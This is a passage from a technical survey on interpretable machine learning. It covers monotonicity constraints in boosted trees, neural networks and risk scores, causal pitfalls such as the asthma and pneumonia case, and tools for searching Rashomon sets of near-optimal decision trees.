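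Imposing the requirement raises the Brier score from 0.1892 to 0.1898. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The fitted curve is flat wherever the observed rates fell as offences increased, so it only partly reflects the view of an expert who believes that every extra offence adds risk.

Isotonic regression can also correct a finished model's probabilities. Zhu and colleagues used it to adjust their scores to a new group of hospitals, based on a random sample of 2,000 patients from those hospitals. An analyst can apply the same procedure to a single curve of an additive model, one of the edits described in the section on editing these models.

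### Boosted trees

For each input, the analyst specifies whether the model's output can only rise as the input increases, can only fall, or is unconstrained. A boosted tree model adds up the outputs of many small trees. A sum of trees that are monotone in the same direction is also monotone, so the training program only has to enforce the constraint on each tree.

XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used packages, reject any split on a marked input that would give the lower output to the wrong side. A split further down could still break the rule, so the packages also limit the outputs below each split. Suppose a split at three offences gives 0.1 to people with fewer and 0.5 to the rest. XGBoost's basic method uses the midpoint, 0.3, as the maximum output below the first branch and the minimum below the second. If a later split would give 0.6 to under-25s with fewer than three offences, the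 program reduces it to 0.3. This is stricter than necessary, since 0.6 would be acceptable if under-25s with three or more offences got 0.9. Later trees in the sum can make up some of the difference. CatBoost, a third package, instead adjusts the outputs after each round.

Koklev measured what these constraints cost on five sets of credit data. For each package, he trained models with and without constraints on the same cases and compared them on the same test set. The figures are relative changes averaged over the three packages, so a fall in AUC from 0.800 to 0.792 counts as 1%:

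| Data | Training cases | Constrained inputs | Loss of AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The constraints barely reduced predictive performance on the two largest data sets. The German test set has only 300 cases, too few to detect a drop this small. Performance fell much more on the Polish data, where the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that concentrates on the rare bankruptcies, fell by 14% to 16%. Koklev suggests that 41 constraints were too many for so few cases, although he could not test this separately with five data sets.

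Koklev also trained XGBoost models with the direction of every constraint reversed. This lowered AUC by 8.6% on average, compared with 0.9% for the directions he believed to be right. On Give Me Some Credit the losses were 21.2% and 0.2%, which is strong evidence that his original directions fit the data. On the Polish data, the reversed constraints lowered AUC by only 1.6 times as much as the original ones. Koklev attributes this to the structure of the data, but some of the 41 original directions may also have been wrong. The test needs only one extra training run, and an expert can use it to catch a mistaken requirement before anyone uses the model.

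### Lattices and neural networks

A lattice stores a prediction for each point on a grid of input values and interpolates between these points. With two inputs and two values of each, the grid has four points. The lattice is monotone in prior offences if the prediction at each point is at least as high as at the neighbouring point with fewer offences, and the training program enforces these inequalities. With 20 such inputs, the grid would have more than a million points, so deep lattice networks combine many small lattices.

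The simplest of three ways to make a neural network monotone is to add a penalty to the loss whenever the prediction at a training case moves in the wrong direction as an input changes. Sartor and colleagues point out that this controls the network only near the training data, so the network can still break the rule for unusual cases.

Another way is to design the network so that it cannot break the rule. If every weight is zero or positive and every unit's output rises with its input, then each layer is monotone and so is the whole network. The most common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. But with these weights, a network of ReLUs can only produce curves that get steeper, so it cannot represent a risk that rises and then levels off. Sartor and colleagues proved that four layers are enough to match any monotone function at any finite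 number of points if the layers alternate between units that level off on the left and units that level off on the right.

Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, build the guarantee into networks made of adjustable curves. Each curve rises if its coefficients are in increasing order, so they calculate each coefficient from the previous one:

$$\gamma_k = \gamma_{k-1} + e^{\omega_k}$$

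Because *e*^ω is always positive, the coefficients increase whatever values ω takes in training. The guarantee also holds for inputs unlike any in the training data.

The third way is to train an ordinary network and then have a solver search for violations of the requirement. If the solver proves there are none, the network is certified. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) describes a variant that alternates between training, searching for violations and repairing them. These searches can be too slow to be practical.

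Sartor and colleagues compared nine monotone methods on COMPAS reoffending data. Their own network got 69.5% of cases right, monotone XGBoost 68.5% and deep lattice networks 67.9%. Krasnov and colleagues later reported 69.6% for their method. These figures help in choosing among monotone methods, but they do not show how requiring monotonicity affects accuracy, because all of the models are monotone.

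Krasnov and colleagues compared monotone and unconstrained networks on artificial data where the true function was always monotone. With six inputs, the unconstrained network had a mean squared error of 16,063, and the monotone network had an error of 0.05. The unconstrained network had badly overfitted, and a better-tuned one might have closed much of the gap. Still, a correct requirement can prevent a large error when a flexible model has too little data.

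### Integer programs for risk scores

A risk score has whole-number points, so training one means solving an integer program, which is a search for the whole numbers that minimise the loss while meeting a list of conditions. The shortcut of fitting an ordinary model and rounding its weights often produces scores that fail the requirements of practical use, according to *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026). Zhu and colleagues tested AutoScore, a program that scales and rounds weights, and some of its scores ranked patients worse than guessing.

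Most requirements are easy to add to an integer program. If a risk factor may not lower the score, the condition is β*ⱼ* ≥ 0. If two high-risk medications must count for at least as much as one, the points for "two" must be at least the points for "one". To limit the number of items to *s*, the program gives each item a switch *uⱼ* that is 0 or 1:

$$-M u_j \le \beta_j \le M u_j, \qquad \sum_j u_j \le s$$

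Here *M* is the largest number of points allowed. An item whose switch is 0 must have 0 points, and at most *s* switches can be 1.

RiskSLIM, the program from *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), solves such problems and certifies that the result is optimal. As it searches, it calculates a lower limit on the loss of any allowed score. When the loss of the best score found so far reaches that limit, no allowed score can be better. On public data sets, this took minutes.

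RiskSLIM is too slow for scores as large as those used in intensive care, so Zhu and colleagues extended FasterRisk, which gives up the certificate for speed. Their version, GroupFasterRisk, limits the number of medical variables and can make the score monotone in any of them. It first turns each variable into a series of yes-or-no steps. Suppose the steps for the Glasgow Coma Score are worth 4 points at 6 or below, another 4 at 8 or below, and another 2 at 12 or below:

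| Coma score | Steps that apply | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | none | 0 |
| 10 | 12 or below | 2 |
| 7 | 12 or below, 8 or below | 6 |
| 5 | all three | 10 |

If no step may have negative points, a lower coma score can never reduce the predicted risk. The error described earlier, where the most deeply unconscious patients seemed safer, can occur only if the step at the bottom of the scale is negative. If that step were worth −3 points instead of 4, a patient with a coma score of 5 would get 3 points, fewer than a patient with a score of 7.

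Zhu and colleagues trained scores on 30,238 intensive-care patients and tested them on a separate database from hospitals across the United States. The monotone scores did slightly better on the new hospitals:

| Variables in the score | AUC, monotone | AUC, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.844 | 0.840 |
| 15 | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| 40 | 0.864 | 0.863 |

Each row compares only one pair of scores, so these small gains suggest that the constraints did no harm but are weaker evidence that they reliably help. Training took at most two hours on a laptop. The constraints cannot yet describe U-shaped risks, which matters in intensive care because many measurements are dangerous when too high or too low.

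### Searching for fairer scores under monotonicity

Singh and Castillo combined constrained training with a search of the Rashomon set. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its 43 inputs include facts that cannot change, such as age at first offence, and others that can, such as education. Prison staff expect progress in rehabilitation to reduce the predicted risk.

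The researchers first coded every input so that a higher value meant a higher risk, and trained a score called SLIM in which no input could have negative points. They then searched other monotone scores with a loss close to SLIM's, using tolerances from 0.01 to 0.05, for those with the smallest gap Δ between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Their program, FairSLIM, tracks only the highest and lowest error rates instead of comparing every pair of groups, so the number of conditions grows only in proportion to the number of groups.

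At a tolerance of 0.01, the search produced 78 scores from ten starting points. The last row of the table gives each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the 78 assigns. All figures are percentages or percentage points for 1,881 people released in 2019:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | FPR | FNR | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, as used | 55.3 | 5.2 | 84.3 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| CatBoost, monotone | 70.7 | 46.6 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 5.4 |
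| SLIM, monotone | 70.0 | 43.0 | 17.0 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| FairSLIM, lowest risk | 70.6 | 27.8 | 31.1 | 0.5 | 5.9 |

A monotone score that staff can add up by hand did about as well as monotone boosted trees. Both did much better than RisCanvi, partly because they were trained on far more cases. The study had no unconstrained SLIM for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the monotonicity constraint reduced performance. Even with the constraint, many different scores remained. The points for individual inputs varied widely among the 78 scores, although two scores picked at random agreed on 91% of people.

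The evidence on fairness is weaker. SLIM's gap in false positive rates was 30.1 points on the training data and 2.5 on the test data, so a gap measured in training is weak evidence of the gap in use. The test set also includes few people from some groups. If women made up the same share of releases in 2019 as in the full data, the test set contains about 70 women, and probably fewer than half of them reoffended. A 5-point gap in their false negative rate could easily be due to chance.

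Assigning the lowest risk keeps the result monotone because the minimum of several monotone scores is also monotone. It reduces false alarms but misses more people who go on to reoffend, 31.1% against 17.0% for SLIM. Singh and Castillo defend this trade-off with the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused.

The monotonicity requirement also allows an input to have 0 points, so progress in education might leave a prisoner's score unchanged unless the analyst requires at least one point for it. And the requirement guarantees that progress won't raise the score only within a single model. If the prison service retrains the model between two assessments, a prisoner's score can rise despite their progress.

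### Constraining or choosing afterwards

Constrained training finds the most accurate model that meets a requirement. Choosing afterwards looks among the accurate models for one that meets it. The two are closely related. Let *L*_C be the lowest loss of any model in the class that meets requirement *C*:

$$L_C = \min_{f \in F,\; f \text{ meets } C} L(f)$$

The Rashomon set contains a suitable model exactly when *L*_C ≤ *L*(*f\**) + ε. An analyst with a single known requirement can therefore check this by training twice, once with the requirement and once without, without listing the models in the set. This works only if the training program finds the true minimum. XGBoost and GroupFasterRisk may miss it, so failing to find a suitable model with them doesn't prove that none exists.

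A neural network or boosted-tree model built to be monotone meets that requirement for every possible input, but it may be less accurate than the user would accept. The user could instead search the Rashomon set, where every model is accurate enough by definition, but possibly none of them meets the requirement. Nobody can list the whole set for boosted trees or neural networks, so building the requirement into training is often the only practical way to guarantee it.

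Training one model under constraints usually takes less computing time than listing all the equally accurate models, as Rudin and colleagues acknowledge, although integer programs can be slow. Singh and Castillo gave SLIM four hours for each of ten runs, and none reached a proven optimum. An analyst computes the list only once but needs a new constrained run each time the expert changes the requirements. If listing the trees takes 30 minutes and a constrained run takes one minute, the list saves computing time only after 30 changes. It can be worthwhile much sooner, because each new run also takes up the expert's time waiting and the analyst's time writing a new formulation.

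A search of stored models can use any rule a program can calculate, but constrained training can enforce only the rules its software supports. For example, GroupFasterRisk cannot impose a U-shaped risk, but an analyst could search its pool for scores that happen to have one.

**Conflicting requirements.** An integer program with contradictory requirements has no solution, and the solver will report this but may not identify which requirements conflict. Penalties hide the conflict because training returns a compromise that may satisfy none of the requirements. Monotonicity constraints also hide it. A model that gives everyone the same prediction satisfies all of them, so training always succeeds and the only sign of conflict is lower accuracy. A full list of the equally accurate models makes the conflict easier to find. Suppose 900 of 10,000 trees are monotone in prior offences, 400 leave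 out age, and none does both. The expert can see which two requirements conflict and decide which matters more.

Many projects can use both methods. GroupFasterRisk applies the known requirements whenever it swaps one feature for another, so every score in its pool meets them and doctors can choose among the scores on other grounds. However, a mistaken requirement can remove the models that would have exposed the mistake. Koklev therefore recommends also training an unconstrained model and comparing its curves with the constrained model's. If an unconstrained curve clearly runs opposite to the required direction over a range with many cases, the expert should reconsider the requirement before imposing it.

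## Requirements that are claims about causes

Comparing a requirement with an unconstrained model can mislead when the requirement is a claim about causes. A doctor who says that asthma must not lower a pneumonia patient's risk means that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous when patients get the same care. Hospital records describe how patients fared under the care they received, which may have depended on whether they had asthma. In one well-known project, asthma was associated with lower risk in the records, but the doctors had good reason to overrule that pattern.

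### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

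The doctors the team consulted considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract published by the scientific society AAAS. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they were less likely to die than the general population. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. This explanation is plausible but rests on medical judgement, as Caruana and colleagues do not compare asthmatic patients who did and did not receive intensive care.

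A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit could send asthmatic patients home without the care that had kept them alive. The team could have corrected this error in the neural networks, but had no way to find others like it. For example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women received more aggressive treatment. The team therefore went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. That model had learned the same asthma pattern, but anyone could see its weight for asthma and change it.

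Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model that also included some pairs of inputs on data from 14,199 of these patients, 11% of whom had died. Its test AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The model again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that earlier or more aggressive care explained these patterns too, but had not yet investigated.

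In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) used GAM Changer, their program for changing shape functions by hand, to edit an additive model from this work. A machine-learning researcher made the edit on a video call with a physician and two other researchers. They set asthma's contribution to zero, so that the model treats asthmatic patients as having average risk, other things being equal. They call this edit conservative because one might argue that asthma should raise the predicted risk, and they add that only further experiments could show whether the model needs more adjustment.

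### Why the best-fitting model is dangerous

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose we have records of 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of them with asthma. All the patients with asthma received intensive care, and 5% of them (5 patients) died. Under ordinary care, 20% of them would have died. The other 900 patients received ordinary care, and 10% of them (90 patients) died.

The hospital now wants to give its 100 intensive-care beds to the next 1,000 patients according to their predicted risk. It can use one of three models:

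| Model | Risk with asthma | Risk without asthma | Brier score on the records | Expected deaths among 100 asthmatic patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit to the records | 5% | 10% | 0.0858 | 20 |
| Asthma effect removed | 10% | 10% | 0.0860 | 18.5 |
| Correct for ordinary care | 20% | 10% | 0.0880 | 5 |

If the hospital follows the best-fitting model, it gives every bed to patients without asthma, and 20 asthmatic patients die instead of 5. Even if intensive care saved everyone who got a bed, it would prevent at most 10 deaths among the other patients, so the hospital would have at least 5 more deaths than before.

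Removing the asthma effect barely helps here, because all patients then have the same predicted risk and the hospital has to assign beds by lottery. The same edit would protect every asthmatic patient if the hospital had enough beds to admit anyone with a predicted risk above 8%. Whether a conservative edit is enough therefore depends on how the hospital uses the predictions.

Held-out data from the same hospital would not reveal the danger. On such data, the best-fitting model has an AUC of 0.53, while the model that is correct for ordinary care has an AUC of 0.47, which is worse than guessing. Koklev's check of reversing a constraint would also give the wrong answer, because asthma appears to lower the risk in the records.

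### When the right model is outside the Rashomon set

In this example, the Brier score of the correct model is 2.6% above the lowest. An expert could find the model in a Rashomon set with a relative tolerance of 3%, but a set with a tolerance of 2% does not contain it. The extra loss equals the share of patients with asthma times the square of the error in their risk:

$$0.10 \times (0.20 - 0.05)^2 = 0.00225$$

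If 30% of the patients had asthma, the correct model would be 8.7% worse than the best. More records of the same kind would not reduce this difference, but they would reduce sampling error. An analyst who bases the tolerance on sampling error would therefore set a smaller tolerance and be more likely to exclude the correct model.

The choice of loss also affects which models belong to the set. With a cut-off at 50%, all three models predict that everyone survives, so they have the same error rate and all belong. The expert can then choose the correct one, but only with knowledge from outside the records.

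Constrained training does not recover the correct model either. If the analyst requires that asthma never lower the risk, the program merges the two groups, as in isotonic regression, and predicts a 9.5% risk for everyone.

The missing 20% is not in the records because no asthmatic patient received ordinary care. As far as the records show, their death rate under ordinary care could be anything from 0% to 100%, so intensive care may have prevented up to 95 deaths per 100 patients or caused up to 5. More observational data cannot narrow these bounds. Parikh cites work by the econometrician Charles Manski on bounds of this kind.

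Parikh describes this as a Rashomon effect with a tolerance of zero, since the competing causal explanations fit the data exactly equally well. This is true of "asthma protects patients" and "intensive care protects patients with asthma". But a model that predicts death without considering care has to give a single risk estimate for asthmatic patients, and the estimate that fits best is dangerously low.

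### Allowing for unmeasured inputs

*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) widens the Rashomon set to allow for missing inputs. Its method, UNIVERSE, gives bounds on a variable's importance, measured by how much shuffling that variable raises the loss.

Suppose that the outcome depends on the recorded inputs *x* and on something unrecorded, *u*, such as the kind of care. Each value of *u* has its own sub-model, which gives the correct predictions for patients with that value. A sub-model may fit the full data set poorly because it is correct for only some of the patients. But if the user can put an upper limit on the loss of every sub-model, the set of all models within that limit contains them all, provided they belong to the model class. The true importance of variable *j* then lies, with high probability, in the interval

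$$\left[\min_{f \in R} \Phi_j(f) - \tau_j - \alpha,\;\; \max_{f \in R} \Phi_j(f) + \tau_j + \alpha\right]$$

Here Φ*ⱼ*(*f*) is the variable's importance to model *f* in the data. *R* is the widened set, with a further allowance for sampling error and the penalty on size. The term α allows for sampling error in the importance, and τ*ⱼ* allows for a sub-model relying on the variable more heavily in its own group than among other patients.

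Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four data sets, about reoffending, student dropout, loans and wine. They generated the outcomes with two different trees and hid which tree applied to each case. The intervals contained the true importance in more than the required 80% of trials on all four. However, they gave the method the true loss limit and the true τ*ⱼ*, which in practice the user has to estimate without knowing what is missing.

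The researchers also applied UNIVERSE to the FICO loan data, where every near-best tree relies on the outside risk estimate, a score that banks often pay for. The best tree had a loss of 0.29. When the sub-models are allowed a loss of up to 0.32, the interval for the score's importance includes zero. The researchers conclude that other features could easily replace the score. This conclusion goes further than the result, which allows for such a feature but does not identify one. UNIVERSE also measures only how much a variable helps prediction, so a doctor cannot use it to learn what would happen to asthmatic patients under different care.

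### Changing the target, the data or the experiment

A model for allocating care can predict severe illness instead of death. Tajgardoon, Samayamuthu and colleagues (2019), in *Patient-Specific Explanations for Predictions of Clinical Outcomes*, predicted "dire outcomes" of pneumonia. These were death within 30 days, severe complications such as a stroke, and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, respiratory or cardiac arrest, or shock. Of 2,287 patients, 261 had at least one of these outcomes.

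With this target, the outcome counts as bad if an asthmatic patient survived respiratory failure in intensive care. It still counts as good if doctors admitted the patient early enough to prevent the failure, so changing the target would correct only part of the problem. Asthma was not among the 41 inputs, so the study does not show how large that part is.

The new target also depends on doctors' decisions. *Sequential organ failure assessment score is an excellent operationalization of disease severity*, a study of hospital patients with pneumonia, used death or qualified intensive care as its outcome. The researchers expected this to be easier to predict than death alone, because the scores they compared use measurements that doctors also consult when deciding on intensive care. A high AUC on such a target may partly reflect how well a score predicts what doctors do.

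Caruana and colleagues mention the cruder option of recording every asthmatic patient as having died. The model would then give these patients priority, but its predicted risks would be far too high because the data would count patients who survived with care as deaths.

An analyst can leave asthmatic patients out of the training data, but then needs a separate rule for them. Removing only the asthma input keeps those patients in the data, but the model may still learn part of the pattern from a related input such as wheezing.

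A better solution is to record the treatment and predict the outcome under each option. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for models that guide treatment. This approach requires either large, detailed randomised trials or observational data in which no unrecorded factor influences both the treatment and the outcome. The data must also include patients who received each option, and the invented hospital has no asthmatic patients who received ordinary care.

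A trial that randomly assigned asthmatic patients to ordinary or intensive care would measure the missing death rate directly. In the invented example, it would cause 15 extra deaths for every 100 patients assigned to ordinary care. Caruana and colleagues note that randomising care to obtain unbiased data is usually unethical.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best test of a finished model. Some caregivers, chosen at random, get access to the model, and the researchers compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. This measures the effect of using the model, including any change in treatment. The trial still exposes patients to the model's mistakes, so doctors should correct the known ones first. Such trials are also not always feasible.

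Monitoring accuracy after a hospital adopts a model is no substitute. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone and then decides to reserve it for patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment, although it helps them most. With invented numbers for two groups of equal size:

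| Six-month survival | Fast-growing tumours | Slow-growing tumours | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, everyone treated | 40% | 60% | 0.60 |
| After, only slow-growing tumours treated | 25% | 60% | 0.68 |

The model's AUC rises because using the model has harmed the patients for whom it predicted poor survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC cannot fall when a treatment helps every group and the hospital reserves it for patients with good predicted survival. They also prove that if the predicted probabilities are accurate both before and after the hospital adopts the model, using it has not changed outcomes. The proofs assume that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one.

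With the asthma model, by contrast, 20% of asthmatic patients with a predicted risk of 5% would die once they received ordinary care. Monitoring would detect this error, but only after the deaths.

### Total and conditional effects

An expert who is right about causes can still state a requirement that excludes the correct model. "Risk rises with age" usually describes a *total effect*, which includes everything that ageing changes. Requiring a model to be monotone in age instead constrains a *conditional effect*, the change in the prediction when age rises and every other input stays fixed.

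A feature's total effect and its coefficient in a model can have opposite signs. In an invented example, each decade of age adds one point of frailty, and each point of frailty adds 0.5 to a risk score. Older people are also more likely to be vaccinated, which lowers the score by 0.1 per decade. The total effect of a decade is 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4. In a model that includes frailty but not vaccination, the coefficient for age is −0.1, because the older of two equally frail people is more likely to be vaccinated. Requiring that the prediction never fall with age would rule out this correct model.

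The analyst should therefore ask the doctor whether the older of two equally frail patients is at higher risk. If the doctor can vouch only for the total effect of age, the analyst can leave age unconstrained and check that the average prediction rises from one age group to the next, with frailty varying as it does among real patients.

Westreich and Greenland (2013) explain in *The Table 2 Fallacy* why coefficients from a single model can mean different things. Their example is a causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Age affects smoking, age and smoking affect the chance of HIV infection, and all three affect the risk of stroke. A regression of stroke on all three gives the total effect of HIV, but its coefficient for smoking leaves out the harm smoking does by making HIV infection more likely. The coefficient for age leaves out the harm that comes through smoking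 and through HIV.

An unmeasured cause of both smoking and stroke makes the last two coefficients harder to interpret. Suppose the cause is stress, and older people and stressed people smoke more. Then among people who smoke the same amount, the younger ones are more likely to be stressed. The model attributes some of the harm from stress to being young, so age looks less dangerous than it is. The coefficient for HIV remains correct, because in this graph stress affects HIV infection only through smoking.

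A requirement on the direction of every input's effect is therefore a set of separate causal claims, one for each input. According to *Reflection on modern methods*, an article on regression for prediction and causal questions, each total effect generally needs its own model. Caruana and colleagues similarly warn that an additive model's curves can change when an analyst adds or removes a correlated input and retrains.

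### Evidence that can separate the models

A causal graph can sometimes be tested against the data. If smoking affects stroke only through blood pressure in the graph, and nothing else links the two, then smokers and non-smokers with the same blood pressure should have the same stroke risk. A clear difference would count against the graph.

However, many graphs make the same predictions. As Parikh explains, data in which *X* and *Z* are unrelated once *Y* is known fit a chain from *X* through *Y* to *Z*, and also a graph in which *Y* causes both. Changing *X* would affect *Z* in the chain but not in the other graph. In the asthma case, asthma affects care, and both affect death. Every pair has a direct link, so the graph implies no independence that could be tested against the records. Drawing it is still useful because it shows that the analyst needs data on care.

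Comparing hospitals or periods can reveal patterns that depend on local practice. Suppose a second hospital in the invented example sends a random half of its asthmatic patients to intensive care. Their overall death rate is 12.5%, halfway between the 5% rate with intensive care and the 20% rate without it, and above the 10% rate for other patients. The asthma effect has changed sign, which is a sign that the first model's pattern depended on how its hospital treated asthmatic patients. If doctors had instead chosen the sickest half for intensive care, the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of care.

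Like the kidney-injury network described earlier, the pneumonia model uses doctors' test orders as a clue. It predicts lower risk for patients with no recorded blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy.

A stable pattern may still not be causal, because hospitals everywhere may treat asthma in the same way. Low death rates among people with asthma also appear in later data on other illnesses. In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, a study of severe sepsis, 21.6% of 125 patients with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of 2,327 patients without asthma. All of these patients were in intensive care, so admission alone does not explain the difference. *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality*, a meta-analysis of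 COVID-19 patients, found no clear difference (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.10). Earlier care or differences in age could produce such results, or asthma may add little risk in these illnesses. Parikh lists as an open question whether analysts can identify, before anyone uses the models, which ones will remain accurate when conditions change.

Data on the effects of changing treatment can show which model is correct when stability cannot. In the invented example, the best-fitting model predicts 2 or 3 deaths among 50 asthmatic patients under ordinary care, while the correct model predicts 10. A hospital might get such data without an experiment if it ran out of intensive-care beds for a time. The comparison would be informative only if the patients who didn't get beds were otherwise similar to those who did, and nothing else about their care had changed.

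## Searching a full list of decision trees

If an expert can state a requirement exactly, a program can check every tree in the full list and return the ones that meet it. But experts often think of a requirement only when they see a tree that breaks it, and few would read a thousand trees one by one. Experts therefore also need a way to see what the trees have in common, discard large groups and compare the few that remain.

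### Drawing a thousand trees as rings

*TIMBERTREK* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes the first interactive tool for exploring all the trees in a Rashomon set. TimberTrek starts by breaking every tree into its decision rules, one for each endpoint.

Take two invented trees that predict reoffending. Both first ask whether the person has more than three prior offences, and predict reoffending if so. Otherwise, tree A asks whether the person is under 25, and tree B asks whether they have any juvenile offences. Each tree has three rules. TimberTrek merges the rules that begin alike into a *prefix tree*, which stores each shared beginning only once:

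- More than three prior offences (A and B)
- Three or fewer prior offences
  - Under 25 (A)
  - 25 or over (A)
  - Some juvenile offences (B)
  - No juvenile offences (B)

The program draws the prefix tree as concentric rings. The innermost ring contains the first condition of every rule, the next ring contains the second condition, and so on. Each condition has a sector, which is wider if more trees lie beyond it. A sector's colour shows the input and its shade shows the range of values, so "no prior offences" and "more than three" are two shades of one colour. A grey sector marks the end of a rule and links to a tree that contains that rule. A user can therefore reach the same tree through any of its rules.

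Clicking a sector moves it to the centre, and the rings then show only the rules that continue from that condition. Hovering over a grey sector shows the whole tree with the rule highlighted.

Users can also filter the list by accuracy, depth, the inputs a tree uses, and the smallest number of training cases at any endpoint. The last filter removes trees whose predictions are based on very little data. If 12 of the 20 people at an endpoint reoffended, for example, the observed rate of 60% has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

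Each tree opens in its own window, so users can put several side by side. Less accurate endpoints look fainter, and an optional setting makes each branch's width proportional to its share of the training cases. Users can bookmark the trees they like, add comments explaining why, and export the trees and comments. Wang and colleagues expect these comments to help auditors who check a model before anyone uses it. Written reasons also give some protection against x-hacking, although a user could pick a tree for its convenient explanations and invent a better reason afterwards. Wang and colleagues also offer a free web version where people can upload their own list of trees.

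### Two hypothetical searches

The TimberTrek paper illustrates the tool with two scenarios that combine real data with invented users. It reports no test with real users, so the scenarios show what someone could do with the tool, but not whether people choose well with it.

In the first example, a data scientist called Mei wants a model to inform bail decisions. She loads 1,365 trees for the COMPAS data, all with a loss within 5% of the lowest. Together, the trees contain 5,384 decision paths. The inner ring shows that more than half of the trees split on prior offences first. She searches for trees that don't use prior offences and finds none. The sectors for sex are small, so she guesses that sex matters least.

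Mei does not want a bail decision to depend on age or sex, so she filters out every tree that uses either. This leaves 33 trees. She looks through them, chooses one that is accurate and short enough to memorise, and writes down why she chose it.

The 33 trees make up 2.4% of the list. If Mei had looked at 50 trees drawn at random, she would have had a 29% chance of missing all 33. These trees may still reflect age indirectly, because older people have had more time to accumulate offences.

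In the second scenario, a developer called Robaire needs a model for car insurance quotes that his company can explain to customers. The data describe cars and whether each one is acceptable. His list has 911 trees with a median accuracy of 92%. About half split first on the number of people the car can carry, and the rest on its safety rating. Robaire opens the tool twice to compare the two groups side by side. Almost all the trees use both inputs in their first two splits and differ only in later ones. To keep the model simple and avoid overfitting, he picks two trees that use only capacity and safety.

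The smallest trees within the tolerance can make noticeably more errors than the larger ones, so Robaire should compare their error rates. If the larger trees are also more accurate on held-out data, their extra questions capture some real patterns.

TimberTrek works only for trees that predict one of two outcomes. It also cannot handle trees with many levels, and it cannot handle many inputs because users could not tell the colours apart.

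### Optimising a second aim with a loop

A user who can express an aim as a number does not need a picture. The problem is to find

$$\min_{f \in R(\varepsilon)} g(f) \quad \text{subject to } f \text{ meeting requirement } C,$$

where *g* is the second measure, such as the gap in error rates between two groups. A program goes through the list, skips every tree that fails *C*, calculates *g* for the others and keeps the tree with the lowest value. Rudin and colleagues point out that such a simple loop is enough for any problem with constraints or several aims. With 1,365 trees and the 6,907 people in the COMPAS data, it takes about 9.4 million predictions, which an ordinary computer can make in seconds.

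An invented list of five trees shows how it works:

| Tree | Error | Uses age | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | yes | 9 points |
| 2 | 30.2% | no | 7 points |
| 3 | 30.5% | yes | 2 points |
| 4 | 30.9% | no | 4 points |
| 5 | 31.0% | no | 6 points |

If the tree must not use age, the loop returns tree 4. If the expert then drops that requirement, running the loop again returns tree 3 without any retraining. An expert who cannot say how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap can ask for every tree that no other tree beats on both measures. Among the trees without age, these are trees 2 and 4. Tree 5 is excluded because tree 4 has both a lower error and a smaller gap.

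Arslan and colleagues did this with the 10 million most accurate trees on a list. Their second measure was the difference between two groups in the true positive rate, which is the share of actual positive cases that the model identifies. Their program handles measures that it can calculate by combining values from a tree's branches. For example, the number of correctly identified people in each group is the sum of the numbers in the two branches below the first question.

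A loop can also show what would happen without some of the data. Suppose an engineer distrusts *k* of the *n* training records. Xin and colleagues proved that the best tree without those records is already on the list if the relative tolerance is at least

$$\frac{2k}{n \, L(f^*)}.$$

If the engineer distrusts 1% of the records and the lowest loss is 0.30, a tolerance of 6.7% is enough. The program then only has to recalculate each tree's loss on the remaining records. Xin and colleagues tried this by removing 1% of the cases from survey data about restaurant coupons. Trees that did well on the full data usually still did well, although the best tree could change.

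Part of the winning tree's score in such a search is due to chance, so the analyst should measure the gap again on cases not used in the search.

### When the list has millions of trees

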